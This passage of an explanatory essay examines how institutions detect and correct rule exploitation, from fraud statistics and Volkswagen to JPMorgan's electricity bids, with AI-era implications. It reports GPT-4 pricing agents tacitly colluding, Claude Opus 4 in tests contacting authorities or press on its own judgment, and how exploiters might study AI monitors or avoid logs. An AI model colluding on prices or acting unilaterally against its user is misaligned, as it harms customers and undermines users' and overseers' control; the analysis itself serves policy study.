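Language models may not need long training to keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 quickly settled on high prices in a simulated market. No version of the instructions told the agents to collude, but small changes to the instructions affected how high prices went. The agents' written reasoning included concern about starting a price war. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo and colleagues, 2026) argues that such arrangements break down easily,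 which would make them less of a threat in a market with many different sellers than in a town with two petrol stations.

With both Calvano's programs and the German software, each seller bought or built a tool to raise its own profit, and customers paid more. The tools did not have to outwit anybody, and an authority looking for a clever conspirator would not find one.

### Comments on a tax rule

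AI systems have also begun to affect how governments write rules. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed regulation, invite comments and consider every relevant point before finishing it. In August 2023 the IRS proposed requiring brokers of cryptocurrency and other digital assets to report their customers' sales. It received more than 125,000 letters, some apparently written by AI, according to the National Law Review's *It's Raining Crypto Bots on the IRS* (2024). GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, counted 44,821 comments on the government's website and confirmed that some commenters reported using AI. Nobody knows how many did, because the IRS has no way to identify AI-written comments.

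Organised letter-writing long predates AI, and officials can group identical letters. IRS officials told GAO that AI makes this harder because it writes a different comment for each person, even when they all make the same point. They also said they have to consider every unique comment, whoever or whatever wrote it.

Writing comments with an AI system takes far fewer resources than reading them. Suppose the system can write 100,000 different comments for a cent each, and an official needs five minutes to read one. The campaign would cost $1,000, and reading the comments would take the agency more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work. A company that profits from a loophole could use such a campaign to delay the rule that would close it.

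So far, there is no sign that this has worked. Officials said the comments did not substantially change their timetable, because they had enough staff at the time. The IRS issued the final rule in two parts, in July and December 2024. Congress overturned the December part the following spring, but nothing suggests the AI-written comments were the reason. Campaigns can also reach this scale without AI. Another tax rule proposed in 2023, on clean hydrogen, drew 29,989 comments after interest groups gave their members templates.

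Early in 2026, the IRS had no policy on AI-written comments and no AI tool for analysing comments on its rules. It had software that finds near-duplicate comments, but had used it for only about five regulations, partly because officials sometimes found it slower than reading by hand. The commenters in 2023 used much weaker models than those available now.

### The "normal technology" prediction

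Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events now looks doubtful, but forecasting contests have not refuted it. Their prediction included people working in teams, and a team of professionals still finished level with the best bots in the summer of 2026. In July, Astral Codex Ten judged the bots very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better at everything else. By November, Alexander thought that AI systems equalled or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. If progress stops near this level, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about forecasting. Alexander expected this to be settled by mid-2028 at the latest.

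Institutions may not be much safer if the prediction holds. FutureSearch's system answered one of Alexander's questions about the distant future in five minutes for $8, using 212 sources. A team of human superforecasters would take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. A tax adviser could therefore request a forecast for every official, court and draft rule that might affect a scheme, which would have been far too expensive with human forecasters. The tax agency could do the same if it bought the tool.

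It is harder to judge the other half of the prediction, that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interest. The experiments on policy views and charitable donations did not test this. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Participants took a quiz that paid for correct answers while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for success. When arguing for wrong answers, Claude succeeded about 46% of the time and the human persuaders about 35%.

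Participants lost money when they believed the AI system, but they thought they were choosing the correct answer. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, not trained professionals. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that this was deception about facts, and that getting someone to give up money knowingly is a different task. The distinction matters little to an institution. An official who approves a false refund because the explanation sounded right costs the agency as much as one who approves it for a bribe, and may be harder to catch because there is no payment to trace.

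## How exploitation was detected, and how long it took

Tips expose more known frauds against employers than any other method, but the typical fraud has run for about a year by then. The statistics mainly cover fraud, because exploiting a lawful loophole leads to no conviction that could be counted, and they leave out schemes that nobody noticed. But some researchers have found ways to estimate how many cases stayed hidden.

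### Who exposed corporate frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies became public. They started from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 and removed the weak ones. They then searched about 800 news articles per case to find who first set events in motion. For the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, although the press had called an employee, Sherron Watkins, the whistleblower.

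In about a third of the cases, the company's own management or board brought the fraud to light. The table covers the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Stock analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |

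Auditors and the SEC, the American markets regulator, together exposed fewer than one in five of the frauds, although the law gives both a role in checking company accounts. Employees often learn about a fraud through their normal work, while a regulator has to look for it.

Money also encouraged people to report fraud. When a company defrauds the American government, a whistleblower can claim 15–30% of what the government recovers. Such rewards are most likely in health care, where employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. But people who exposed fraud could suffer professionally. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the client, compared with about 15% of those who did not.

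### How long frauds last

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), has recent figures on how long frauds lasted. ACFE asked investigators to describe the largest case they had recently completed in which someone defrauded their own employer. The report uses 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

The median fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. A third ended within six months, but 5% lasted more than five years. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%.

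Frauds by more senior people lasted longer. The median was 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 months for managers and 23 months for owners and executives. Senior people can overrule the staff who check the books, and their subordinates have more to fear from reporting them.

A year is long enough for many schemes to become profitable. The invented scheme that took $1 million a week and risked a $90 million fine broke even at week 35. ACFE's sample also includes only completed investigations with an identified culprit, so it leaves out frauds that are still running.

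### Estimating what nobody caught

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much corporate fraud stays hidden. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American public companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers were also searching these companies for similar fraud.

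The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies and that the extra scrutiny exposed everything. On those assumptions:

share of frauds normally detected = rate exposed at other companies ÷ rate exposed at former Andersen clients

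If investigators exposed fraud at 1% of other companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, they would normally catch one fraud in three. The study's best estimate of this rate is similar, at 33% (95% confidence interval 24–45%). Dyck and colleagues concluded that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

The first assumption holds up fairly well. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of actual or likely fraud. The difference in exposed misconduct also largely disappeared in 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded. The second assumption is probably too strong, since some frauds must have gone undetected even under this scrutiny. If so, the normal detection rate is below one in three.

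The best estimate could instead overstate how much misconduct stayed hidden. It relies on 168 corrections to published accounts and only 21 frauds that auditors helped to expose. A new auditor might well have corrected a borderline figure simply because Andersen had approved it, and the method would count that correction as hidden misconduct. Two broader measures gave detection rates of 47% and 52%, although Dyck and colleagues regard those as upper limits.

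People often put the chance of detecting a price-fixing conspiracy at about 15% a year. The figure comes from *Price Fixing* (1991), in which Bryant and Eckard used how long convicted cartels had lasted to estimate that American authorities had at most a 13–17% chance of indicting a given conspiracy in any year.

Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, show why many later writers, including Harrington himself, misread that result. A cartel can end because the authorities catch it or because its members fall out, and durations reveal only the combined chance. If λ is the yearly chance of collapse and ρ the yearly chance of discovery:

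chance of ending = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − ρ)

In every row of this table, a cartel has a 15% chance of ending each year and lasts about 6.7 years on average. The last column assumes that authorities never discover a cartel after it has collapsed.

| Chance of collapse per year | Chance of discovery per year | Cartels ever caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 100% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 67% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 33% |

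The same records are therefore consistent with authorities catching every cartel or only a third of them. We can't use a long average duration among known cases to estimate how many others escaped.

Manipulation of closing share prices appears to escape detection or prosecution far more often. In *Stock Price Manipulation*, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2012) estimated that traders manipulate about 1% of closing prices on four American and Canadian exchanges, and that for each instance regulators prosecuted, 308 to 326 went undetected or unprosecuted.

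Their method jointly estimates who manipulates and who gets caught. They illustrate it with a hypothetical group of 100 people, half of them clever, with 10 manipulators in each half. The police catch nine of the less clever manipulators but only one of the clever ones, so a naive count finds 10. Now suppose 10 people in each half enjoy risk, and these include all nine manipulators caught in the less clever half. Nine in ten risk-lovers in that half are then manipulators, and the same is probably true in the clever half. This raises the estimate to 18, close to the true total of 20.

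To study real share prices, the researchers used clues such as the last day of a quarter, when fund managers have a reason to make their holdings look valuable. They estimated the chance of detection partly from sudden price movements that trigger an exchange's alarms. The result depends heavily on the statistical model, because the 184 prosecuted instances came from only eight legal cases. Regulators may have pursued a few persistent manipulators thoroughly and missed nearly everyone else.

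Neither figure is precise, but the contrast with corporate fraud is plausible. False accounts at a large company can cost investors billions, and many people have reason to look for them. A slightly raised closing price may cost each victim only a few dollars, and few people would notice it. An AI system that ran thousands of small schemes would be more like the share manipulators than Enron.

### Volkswagen and the predictable test

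Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official American emissions test for years because their software could recognise it. The test takes place on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. The software monitored signals such as steering wheel position and ran the exhaust controls fully only when these matched the test. Volkswagen began selling the cars in the United States in 2008.

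Researchers at West Virginia University discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions in 2013 by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had paid them well under $100,000 to test three diesel models. The council expected the American versions to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a second emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

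The university published the results in May 2014, more than five years after sales began, but could not explain them. California's air regulator asked Volkswagen about them, and the company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. The regulator tested the updated cars and found they still polluted too much. American regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee defied instructions and told Californian officials about the software, and the company formally admitted it in September.

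The road test was easy to run because it didn't rely on anything the manufacturer said. Regulators could have run one at any time, but for years they trusted a test that the manufacturer could predict in every detail. The Danish tax agency likewise had no independent check on the documents supporting claims for dividend tax refunds.

### Madoff and the unanswered complaints

Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones. His clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. The SEC received warnings about him for 16 years but never uncovered the fraud.

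In 2009, the SEC's inspector general published a report on the agency's handling of the Madoff case. The agency received six substantive complaints about Madoff between June 1992 and December 2008, according to TIME's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*. The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations, but none was thorough. Staff accepted contradictory answers from Madoff, and some junior staff didn't understand options trading or Ponzi schemes.

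Several of the warnings came from professional investors. Hedgeweek reported that a hedge fund manager complained in 2003 after examining two funds that had placed money with Madoff. Harry Markopolos, an analyst whose employer had asked him to match Madoff's returns, concluded that nobody could earn them honestly and sent the SEC detailed complaints over several years.

The SEC never checked Madoff's supposed trades with an independent third party, even after he testified in May 2006. The inspector general considered this the worst lapse. Madoff had given investigators his account number at the central depository for American shares. One client's statement implied that Madoff held about $2.5 billion of shares in January 2005. The inspector general later obtained the depository's records, which showed less than $18 million.

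The inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found no evidence that senior officials had interfered to protect Madoff, according to a summary by the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs. The SEC could have uncovered the scheme at any time from June 1992. The scheme ended only because investors asked for their money back during the 2008 financial crisis and Madoff, unable to pay them, confessed.

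This case is hard to sum up with a single detection lag because outsiders had noticed the warning signs by 1992, but nobody at the SEC confirmed them before Madoff confessed. More warnings would probably have helped little, since the agency already had enough and failed to make a simple check. An institution may gain nothing from a better warning system if the person who receives the alerts can't understand them or has no reason to pursue them.

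### Accomplices who talk

Authorities have also learned of cartels from conspirators and documents. *Detecting Cartels* (2005) describes an employee of the American food company Archer Daniels Midland who had helped fix the price of lysine, an animal-feed additive. He came forward in exchange for immunity and helped the FBI film the cartel's meetings. In another case, the Swiss company Clariant bought the business of a member of the cartel in monochloroacetic acid, an industrial chemical. Clariant's managers then found evidence of the cartel and took it to the authorities.

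AI could remove many of the people who might report a fraud. A fraud that needs false invoices, matching bank records and convincing replies to auditors used to require several employees, or a lot of work from one. An AI system could do most of that work for a single owner. It also wouldn't arouse suspicion by spending beyond its means, whereas 84% of the fraudsters in ACFE's cases had shown at least one behavioural warning sign.

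But accomplices may be less of a risk to a fraud than this argument assumes. In ACFE's cases, the median fraud lasted 12 months whether it involved one person, two people, or three or more. If each extra accomplice greatly increased the chance of exposure, the larger groups should have been caught sooner. Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, a study of more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, found that a stronger amnesty policy for members who confess had no significant effect on when cartels broke up.

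Neither result shows that accomplices are harmless to a conspiracy. Cartels can break up without anyone confessing, and amnesty may have discouraged some from forming. Larger groups of fraudsters may also be better at hiding, for example because one member can approve another's false invoice, and this might cancel out the greater risk that someone talks. The median loss in ACFE's cases was $55,000 for one person and $324,000 for three or more, so groups were able to take more. An AI system could give one person much of a group's capacity without adding anyone who might confess.

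Outsiders could still complain. Customers and suppliers together provided almost a third of the tips in ACFE's cases, and rivals would wonder how a competitor earned impossible returns. This protection is weakest when the victim is the public, because no individual taxpayer notices a false refund claim, and a lawful loophole may give nobody a reason to complain.

### Records and AI monitors

AI systems could also leave much better evidence than human conspirators, who can agree on a scheme in conversation and deny it later. A company that provides a model over the internet may keep the user's instructions, the model's replies and the actions the model took. An investigator with a court order could then read the whole plan, including the options the user rejected.

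The AI system might also report its user. In tests Anthropic described in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted the authorities or the press about apparent fraud when its instructions encouraged it to act boldly. A careful exploiter could avoid both risks by running a downloadable model on private computers and deleting the logs. Filing the tax return or placing the order would still leave a record of what the exploiter did, but that record may not show why.

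Authorities are also starting to use AI to find fraud. The US Treasury said machine learning had helped it prevent or recover $1 billion of cheque fraud in the year to September 2024. In September 2025 the British government reported recovering a record £480 million from fraud in a year and said a new AI tool had helped. The IRS has used AI since 2023 to help choose large partnerships to audit, and the SEC set up an AI task force in August 2025.

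This is good evidence that agencies are adopting the tools, but weak evidence that they now catch schemes sooner. The British total includes money that investigators might have recovered anyway, and it doesn't show how long the frauds had lasted. Both governments were also reporting on their own success.

In ACFE's data, frauds caught by automated monitoring had lasted a median of 7 months, compared with 12 months for those exposed by tips. This may be partly because software is good at spotting frauds that are easy to spot early. Automated monitoring caught only a small share of cases.

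A monitor must avoid swamping investigators with false alarms, which is hard when most activity is honest. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimate that 1% of closing prices are manipulated. At that rate, 100,000 closing prices would include 1,000 manipulated ones, and an AI monitor that flagged 90% of those would catch 900.

| Honest prices wrongly flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are correct |
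|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.5% | 900 | 495 | 65% |

If most alerts were false alarms, investigators would waste most of their time and might start to ignore the alerts. AI could help by gathering the records needed to dismiss an innocent trade. It could also have explained options trading to the SEC's junior examiners and drafted the request to the depository, but a person would still have had to send it.

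An exploiter can also use AI to study the monitor. If a tax agency flags unusually large refunds, the exploiter will learn to claim ordinary ones. Volkswagen's software didn't learn, but it similarly took advantage of an emissions test that never changed. Random audits are harder to avoid because the exploiter can't predict them, and so are checks against independent records, because the exploiter doesn't control those records.

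On present evidence, AI probably makes detection harder for agencies that wait for tips and easier for those that already compare claims with independent records. The difference would depend mostly on what the agency checks, since even a very good model can't compare a claim with a record the agency doesn't have.

### Planting false claims

A tax agency could test this by planting false claims in its own system, much as airport officials hide fake weapons in luggage to test their screeners. It would know how many claims it had planted and when each began, so it would not need to estimate how many went undetected. Teams with equal budgets would prepare the claims, some using AI and others not. The agency would assign the claims at random to offices with and without AI monitors, then measure how many each office found within a year and how quickly.

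The AI monitors would have cancelled out the exploiters' advantage if offices with monitors caught the AI-assisted claims as quickly as ordinary offices caught the human teams' claims. If the AI-assisted claims still lasted longer, exploiters would have gained more from the technology than the agency had.

To learn whether real accomplices would talk, which planted claims can't show, researchers would need court records from many frauds committed with AI, showing how many people knew about each one and who first reported it. They could compare these with similar frauds committed without AI. If tips exposed far fewer of the AI-assisted frauds and random audits found many more that nobody had reported, the loss of human accomplices would be a serious problem for detection.

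## How institutions corrected the rules

Once officials discover an exploit, they can rewrite the rule, use emergency powers, exclude the exploiter or apply a broad standard. In well-documented cases, this took from a few hours to about 14 years. The fastest corrections relied on someone's discretion and could impose losses on people who had broken no rule.

### JPMorgan's electricity bids

Power companies in California offer electricity to a grid operator, whose software chooses which plants will run the next day. A large gas plant can't run below a minimum output and may need hours to start or stop. If the operator schedules a plant and the market price doesn't cover its bid, the operator pays the difference. This "make-whole payment" lets owners offer plants without risking a loss.

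In 2010 a JPMorgan subsidiary controlled two old generating units at Huntington Beach that usually cost more to run than the market paid. In September it began a new bidding scheme, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission explained in FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). For a typical unit, it worked like this:

1. JPMorgan priced the unit's minimum output, 91 megawatts, at about $90 per megawatt-hour. This was twice the estimated cost, the most the rules allowed, while the market price averaged $30–35.
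2. It priced the other 134 megawatts at minus $30, which meant offering to pay the operator to take them. The average over the whole output was only about $19, so the software often accepted the bid.
3. The next day, JPMorgan offered to buy back the extra 134 megawatts at slightly above the expected market price. The software often agreed and told the unit to run at its minimum.
4. Because the unit produced none of the extra power, the payment formula largely ignored the negative bids. JPMorgan received its full $90 for the minimum output and also kept the market revenue for the same power.

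On 22 September 2010, one unit earned $71,962 in the market and cost $106,567 to run. A make-whole payment of $159,987 turned that loss into a profit of $125,382. Over six months, the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices and collected $34.6 million in make-whole payments.

The operator noticed the bidding in January 2011, according to The Electricity Forum's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers*. On 25 March it asked FERC to approve a new formula. FERC approved it in May and backdated the change, so JPMorgan could not profit from the delay.

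By then JPMorgan had started another scheme, which took advantage of the software planning only one day at a time. JPMorgan bid minus $30 for the last hours of a day, so the operator scheduled JPMorgan's plants to run at high output until midnight. JPMorgan then bid $999 for midnight to 2 a.m. the next day, when the market price was about $12. The plants couldn't slow down instantly, so the operator had to pay $999 for the power they produced as they slowed.

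This scheme seems to have paid better than the one it replaced. In the 11 weeks to 18 June, JPMorgan's Californian revenue exceeded its operating costs by about $20 million, or $1.8 million a week, compared with about $1 million a week before. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure covers only two units.

FERC counted 12 schemes in California and the Midwest between 2010 and 2012. JPMorgan began ten of them while FERC's enforcement staff were investigating, and its bids prompted five rule changes. Most of the schemes combined an attractive bid, which got a plant scheduled, with a guarantee that required the grid operator to pay a much higher price. The operators blocked one way of collecting the guarantee after another, but they could hardly abolish it, because the grid sometimes needs plants whose costs the market price won't cover.

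The Midwest grid operator twice avoided paying out on JPMorgan's schemes. In October 2010, the operator's software scheduled a plant for the last four hours of a day, and JPMorgan then raised the plant's minimum running time for the next day from four hours to 20. The software would have paid JPMorgan about $2.5 million for power that took $123,000 of gas to produce, but an employee of the operator overrode it. The following February, the operator's system blocked make-whole payments for another scheme, and JPMorgan lost $139,000 in a day.

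After the Enron scandal, Congress gave FERC broad power to prohibit manipulation, so FERC did not have to show that each scheme broke a specific market rule. FERC had concluded that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive". In July 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million, made up of a $285 million penalty and $125 million in alleged unjust profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations.

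If a firm keeps $125 million when it escapes punishment and pays a $285 million penalty when it doesn't, it comes out ahead on average as long as the chance of punishment is below about 30%. Grid operators record every bid, so a firm running a dozen schemes probably has a higher chance of being punished than that. Cases of this kind still arose after the settlement. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2021* includes a settlement with Golden Spread over whether it had improperly increased its make-whole payments in a different regional market. Golden Spread neither admitted nor denied a violation.

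### The silver limits of 1980

Nelson Bunker and William Herbert Hunt, brothers and heirs to a Texas oil fortune, bought so much silver in 1979 that they and a related company controlled about 195 million ounces by the end of the year. That was about 15% of the world's estimated stocks, according to the SEC's *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982). They held roughly half of their silver through futures contracts, agreements to buy at a set price on a later date. The price of silver had risen from under $10 an ounce to more than $34 in five months.

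On 7 January 1980 Comex, the New York metals exchange, limited each trader to 2,000 silver contracts, according to *Speculative Position Limits and Metals*, Berkovitz's 2010 statement to an American regulator's hearing. The Hunts and their company held about 20,000 contracts on two exchanges. *The Silver Crisis* (ThinkAdvisor, 2009) reports that they responded by trading through accounts under different names, much like the wheat trader with twenty accounts.

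On 21 January Comex went further and stopped traders from opening new positions. Silver had peaked above $50 four days earlier, and on 22 January it fell by about $10. On 23 January Comex told brokers to count the Hunt family's main accounts together when applying its limits. The Hunts held some 97 million ounces in futures, so they had to find about $97 million in cash for every dollar the price fell. They stopped paying their brokers in late March, and on 27 March silver fell to $10.80.

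The restrictions helped end the squeeze, but the collapse nearly brought down brokers who had guaranteed the Hunts' contracts. One of them, Bache, was paying $22.5 million a day to cover the family's losses. It asked Comex to reduce the deposits traders had to keep, and the next day Comex cut them by a third, which freed about $80 million for Bache. The Hunts repaid their debts with the help of a $1.1 billion bank loan.

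SEC staff warned that exchanges could "manipulate margin requirements to benefit particular market participants". Reason's *The Silver Trading Caper* asked whether traders who wanted cheaper silver had themselves manipulated the market. The question doesn't prove that they did, but traders who help run an exchange may profit from the emergency rules they vote for.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, could have acted much earlier, since its own economists had recommended limits for vulnerable markets in 1977. It approved the silver limits permanently in April 1980 and then required exchanges to set limits for other commodities. But in 1984 it let Comex triple its silver limits, and in 1992 it let exchanges replace many of their limits on metals with a requirement that traders explain large positions when asked. The CFTC accused the Hunts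 of manipulation only in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80*.

### The cancelled nickel trades

The London Metal Exchange (LME) went further than Comex by cancelling completed trades. In the early hours of 8 March 2022, the price of nickel rose above $100,000 a tonne, more than double the previous day's close. Most of the rise took little over an hour, according to Finadium's *UK FCA fines LME £9.2mn over 2022-related failures*. The Chinese producer Tsingshan and others had bet that the price would fall, and their losses threatened the brokers who guaranteed their trades.

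The LME suspended trading at 8:15 that morning and cancelled all the day's nickel trades, worth about $12 billion according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of claims for nickel trading losses* (2024). The hedge fund Elliott sued over lost profits it put at about $456 million, and Jane Street sued over lost profits it put at about $15 million, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*. Jane Street argued that traders should be able to trust an exchange to respect trades made in good faith (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*).

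The High Court ruled for the LME in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in October 2024. The appeal judges held that the law required the exchange to have the power to cancel trades after extreme price movements, according to City AM's *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed*. They accepted that Elliott's trades were property, but Elliott had always held them subject to that power, as Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains. The LME also has statutory immunity from most damages claims over its regulatory decisions.

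The exchange's own failures had made the emergency worse. It had "price bands" to slow sudden movements, but the junior staff on duty overnight disabled them during the spike, according to FOW (2025). Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the LME £9,245,900 (*Final Notice*, 2025), under 3% of the profits Elliott said it had lost. After the spike, the LME introduced a daily price limit of 15%, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025).

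Cancelling trades, as the exchange did with Elliott's sales, can also discourage the people who would calm a market. Suppose nickel costs $80,000 a tonne, and a trader thinks it equally likely to fall to $50,000 or rise to $100,000. Selling a tonne now offers an average gain of $5,000, and the sale helps restrain the price. If the trader expects the exchange to cancel half of all winning trades and none of the losing ones, the average gain becomes a loss of $2,500. The trader therefore doesn't sell, and the price may climb further.

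### Card counters

Casinos can correct an exploit by refusing to serve players who use it. Blackjack dealers used to deal much of a single deck before reshuffling, so the cards already played changed the odds for the rest of the deck. In *Beat the Dealer* (1962), the mathematician Edward Thorp showed players how to count cards and bet more when the odds favoured them.

A blackjack is an ace with a ten-valued card. It usually pays the player one and a half times the stake, while a dealer with the same hand wins only the stake. A full deck contains four aces and 16 ten-valued cards, so a two-card hand is a blackjack 4.8% of the time. After 12 low cards have been dealt, that rises to 8.2%. The dealer gets more blackjacks too, but the player is paid more for them, so the change is worth about 1.7% of the stake to the player, ignoring ties. That can be enough to overcome the casino's usual advantage.

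On 1 April 1964, Las Vegas casinos changed the rules of blackjack so that players could double their stakes only on a total of 11 and could not split a pair of aces into two hands. Both changes also made the game worse for people who didn't count cards. Many of them stopped playing, and within weeks the casinos restored the old rules.

The casinos then turned to measures that ordinary players would hardly notice, such as using more decks. With six decks, removing the same 12 low cards raises the chance of a blackjack from 4.7% to only 5.1%. Casinos also asked suspected counters to leave. Counters responded by working in teams. Some members made small bets while counting and signalled to a partner when to bet heavily.

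Casinos shared photographs of suspects through a detective agency, Griffin Investigations, which filed for bankruptcy in 2005 after two professional players won a defamation case against it. In 1982, New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled that casinos there could not ban people for counting cards unless the state's gambling regulator allowed it.

Excluding an exploiter avoids making the rule worse for honest users, but the institution must be able to recognise the exploiter and have the right to turn them away. Tax agencies can't exclude people because they have to deal with everyone. Market regulators can suspend a firm, as India's did with Jane Street, but the people behind it may return through a new company. If thousands of firms used the same AI model, banning one firm would not stop the others from trying its methods.

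### Anti-avoidance rules and disclosure

Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities cancel a tax benefit when a transaction complies with the wording of the law but defeats its purpose. Canada introduced one in 1988. Its Supreme Court applied the rule in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), a case about a company with roughly $90 million of unused losses and other deductions. If investors took control of such a company, the law stopped them from using its old losses against profits from a new business. Control normally meant a majority of the votes.

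In 2008 an investor made an agreement that gave it much of the practical power over a company without a majority of the votes. The company started a new business in 2009 and used its tax deductions against the profits. The Supreme Court disallowed the deductions because the arrangement achieved what the law was meant to prevent, even though it complied with the specific rule. A general standard let the court reject a plan that the rule's drafters had not listed, but the decision came 14 years after the company began to use the plan.

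Until 2024 the Canadian rule had no penalty of its own, so a taxpayer who lost usually paid the original tax plus interest. Parliament then added a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit. Leaving out fees and interest, a scheme that saves $10 million and has an even chance of failing in court was worth $5 million on average before the change and is worth $3.75 million now. The scheme would still be profitable on average unless its chance of failure were above 80%. Taxpayers can avoid the penalty by disclosing the transaction, which lets officials examine it sooner.

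Since August 2004, the United Kingdom has required anyone who sells a tax scheme with certain warning signs, such as an unusually high fee or a demand for secrecy, to describe it to the tax authority, usually within five days of offering it. This lets officials learn about a scheme before the first tax return that uses it arrives. The authority gives each scheme a number, which customers put on their returns. In December 2004 a minister warned that when Parliament closed new schemes for avoiding tax on pay, the change would apply from the day of the warning. Like FERC's backdating, this made it riskier to count on Parliament being slow to act.

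The evidence on disclosure is mixed. In *Tax avoidance: tackling marketed avoidance schemes* (2012), the National Audit Office found that disclosure had helped officials change the law. But promoters had disclosed more than 100 new schemes in each of the previous four years, and the tax authority had about 41,000 unresolved cases. The authority later estimated that losses from schemes sold to individuals fell from £1.5 billion in 2013–14 to £0.4 billion in 2020–21. That fall can't be attributed to disclosure alone, because Britain also adopted a general anti-avoidance rule in 2013 and gained the power to collect disputed tax in advance in 2014.

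Some promoters don't disclose their schemes. AI could further weaken the duty to disclose by designing a separate scheme for each taxpayer, with no promoter and no large group of customers with similar returns. The duty can fall on the taxpayer when there is no promoter, but someone who has only asked an AI system for a lower tax bill may not know the duty exists.

### HAWK's withdrawal

A flawed standard can be corrected much faster when nobody depends on it. HAWK was a proposed American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which included an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. One of Anthropic's AI models, working with a single researcher, had found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. HAWK's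 designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

| Case | Starting point | Correction | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Overnight price spike | Exchange cancels the trades | Hours |
| HAWK | Attack published | Designers withdraw it | One day |
| First Californian scheme | Operator notices the bids | New formula takes effect | Two to three months |
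| Silver | Chicago exchange sets limits, October 1979 | Comex bans new positions | About three months |
| Canadian losses | Company starts using them | Supreme Court rules | 14 years |

HAWK's designers had several advantages over a legislature. No one had deployed the scheme, so withdrawing it disrupted no users. If banks and governments had already been using it, replacing it could have taken years. Other experts could check the attack mathematically, and nobody could defend HAWK by arguing that its purpose was different. Anthropic also published the weakness instead of profiting from it.

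Institutions can copy part of this by searching for loopholes before a rule takes effect, as Schneier suggested for tax bills. Attacking HAWK cost $100,000, far less than the $125 million JPMorgan had to give up, although an electricity market would probably be harder to search. A grid operator could have AI systems bid against a copy of its market software, then fix any loopholes they find.

### What discretion costs

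Discretion helped in these cases because it let officials stop schemes they hadn't foreseen. The Midwest operator's employee didn't need a rule about changing a plant's minimum running time mid-schedule, and Canada's judges didn't need a definition of control that covered every possible agreement. A better strategist gains less from studying a rule's wording when somebody can look at the result and refuse to pay.

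But people can't plan around a power if they don't know when officials will use it. An official may also use it to help friends or hide a mistake, and whoever has most to lose will press officials to use it, as Bache did. An AI system that predicts officials well could also exploit the power. A trader who expects an exchange to cancel disastrous trades can take larger risks and leave others to bear the losses.

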